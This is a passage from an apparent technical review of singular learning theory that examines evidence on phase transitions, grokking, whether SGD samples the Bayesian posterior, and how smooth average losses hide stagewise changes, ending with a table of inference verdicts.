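Most later evidence comes from tracking estimates of $\lambda$ during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses these estimates to divide the training of small transformers into stages, both on ordinary text and on linear regression tasks, and calls the result preliminary evidence of a link between the geometry of the loss landscape and how the models develop.

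*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. The agent in the paper has to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. Early in training, it moves up or left at random. Later, it heads for the top left corner, where the cheese often is, and eats the cheese if it can pass it on the way. By the end of training, it goes straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the mean estimates of $\lambda$ in these three phases were 28, 126 and 329.

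The increase fits the hypothesis, but the researchers chose settings that maximized the number of runs with both transitions. At some other settings, the agent skipped the middle phase. The estimate of $\lambda$ also fell gradually during the last phase, while the agent's behaviour barely changed, so a change in $\lambda$ does not always mean a transition. The researchers also did not look for the corresponding switches in the posterior as $n$ grows.

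Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy can predict when a transition happens. The hypothesis, borrowed from chemistry, was that the waiting time depends exponentially on the difference in free energy before and after the transition. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the relation had the expected slope but explained little of the variation. For the toy model of superposition, even the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

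This test was unlikely to succeed, because the time needed to leave a metastable state depends mainly on the height of the barrier, not on how much lower the destination is. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work.

### Does SGD sample the posterior?

Murfet says that going from the amount of data to training time is "not a theoretically justified step". *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also says openly that it models training as idealized Bayesian learning, derives predictions, and tests them on real networks. This is a reasonable method, but its conclusions rest on the tests rather than on the theorems about the posterior.

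Some results support the analogy. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares how often SGD ends at a particular function with that function's posterior probability, considering only functions that fit the training data perfectly. The two correlate strongly, with smaller differences that depend on the optimizer. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that late in training, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a posterior modified to account for which regions it can reach.

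*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion. In a model that it solves exactly, SGD ends up on a one-dimensional line in weight space, while the posterior gives some probability to every region. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is then infinite. This rules out treating the two distributions as identical, but it doesn't show that SGD avoids the regions the posterior favors, since the divergence would be infinite even if the line ran through the most probable region.

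The usual derivation of the analogy also assumes small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that varies slowly across weight space (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). Even if these assumptions hold, training can get stuck. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares a Bayesian theory with transformers trained by Adam without added noise and reports agreement, but only after discarding runs that got stuck in poor minima. If those runs were included, the result would depend on whether training time goes to infinity before or after the noise goes to zero.

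Even if the posterior for a given dataset perfectly matched where training runs end, it would not be enough to infer the path they take to get there. In the network with two weights, for example, reducing the starting weights from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ doubles the wait before the loss drops, but the posterior does not depend on the starting weights.

### How a control variable changed in the retelling

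Rubin and colleagues describe grokking as an equilibrium phenomenon "driven by sample size, noise, or network width". Training time is not on that list.

A November 2025 paper, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describes this result as a potential with one minimum for memorizing and another for generalizing, which exchange stability "as regularization strength or training time increases". But in the original theory, the minima correspond to whether a hidden unit has aligned with a useful feature, and nothing in the theory makes them exchange stability as training goes on.

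The mistake is understandable, because the original uses the word "grokking", which usually refers to a change over time, and notes that networks often behave similarly as training time and dataset size vary. But the 2025 paper relies on this mistake when it calls the theory the strongest justification for describing jumps during training as genuine phase transitions. The theory describes networks in equilibrium, so it cannot provide that justification. The paper's own evidence is a change in vocabulary during the training of a single small model.

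### Smooth averages

The average loss of a language model can hide sudden changes because it covers so many different predictions. Suppose an ability affects one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 7 to 0.1. However abruptly this happens, the average loss falls by only 0.0007. A change would have to be almost 90 times as large to register as a spike in the flagship K2-Horizon run.

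Murfet offers a similar explanation for the smooth loss curves of large models. While one part of a network is on a plateau, another may be steadily memorizing the names of US presidents, so the total loss never levels off. In a language model with about three million parameters, Murfet and colleagues found stages in training that were mostly not visible in the loss curve. Murfet adds that nobody knows yet whether such stages matter in very large models.

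| Inference | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steep curve, so a phase transition | Not without more evidence | A crossover can be equally steep at any one size. The change has to sharpen as the system grows. |
| Threshold in model size, so that size is special | Only if longer training leaves the threshold in place | Larger models may simply learn sooner, as in the example with $t^*(N)$. |
| Jump in exact-match accuracy, so a sudden change inside the model | No | A gradual rise in the accuracy of each token can produce the same jump. |
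| Smooth metric, so no internal change | No | The network that learned addition modulo 113 built its general solution while its test loss was flat. |
| Loss spike, so a new ability | Rarely | Most spikes leave the model much as it was, though some grokking networks improve at a spike. |
| Smooth loss, so smooth abilities | No | The average hides changes that affect few tokens, such as the jumps in the Pythia models. |
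| Sudden change in training, so a switch in the posterior | Plausible in small models | Estimates of $\lambda$ usually rise as expected, but researchers have seldom checked the posterior itself. |
| Switch in the posterior, so a sudden change in training | No | The posterior switches from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD do so. |
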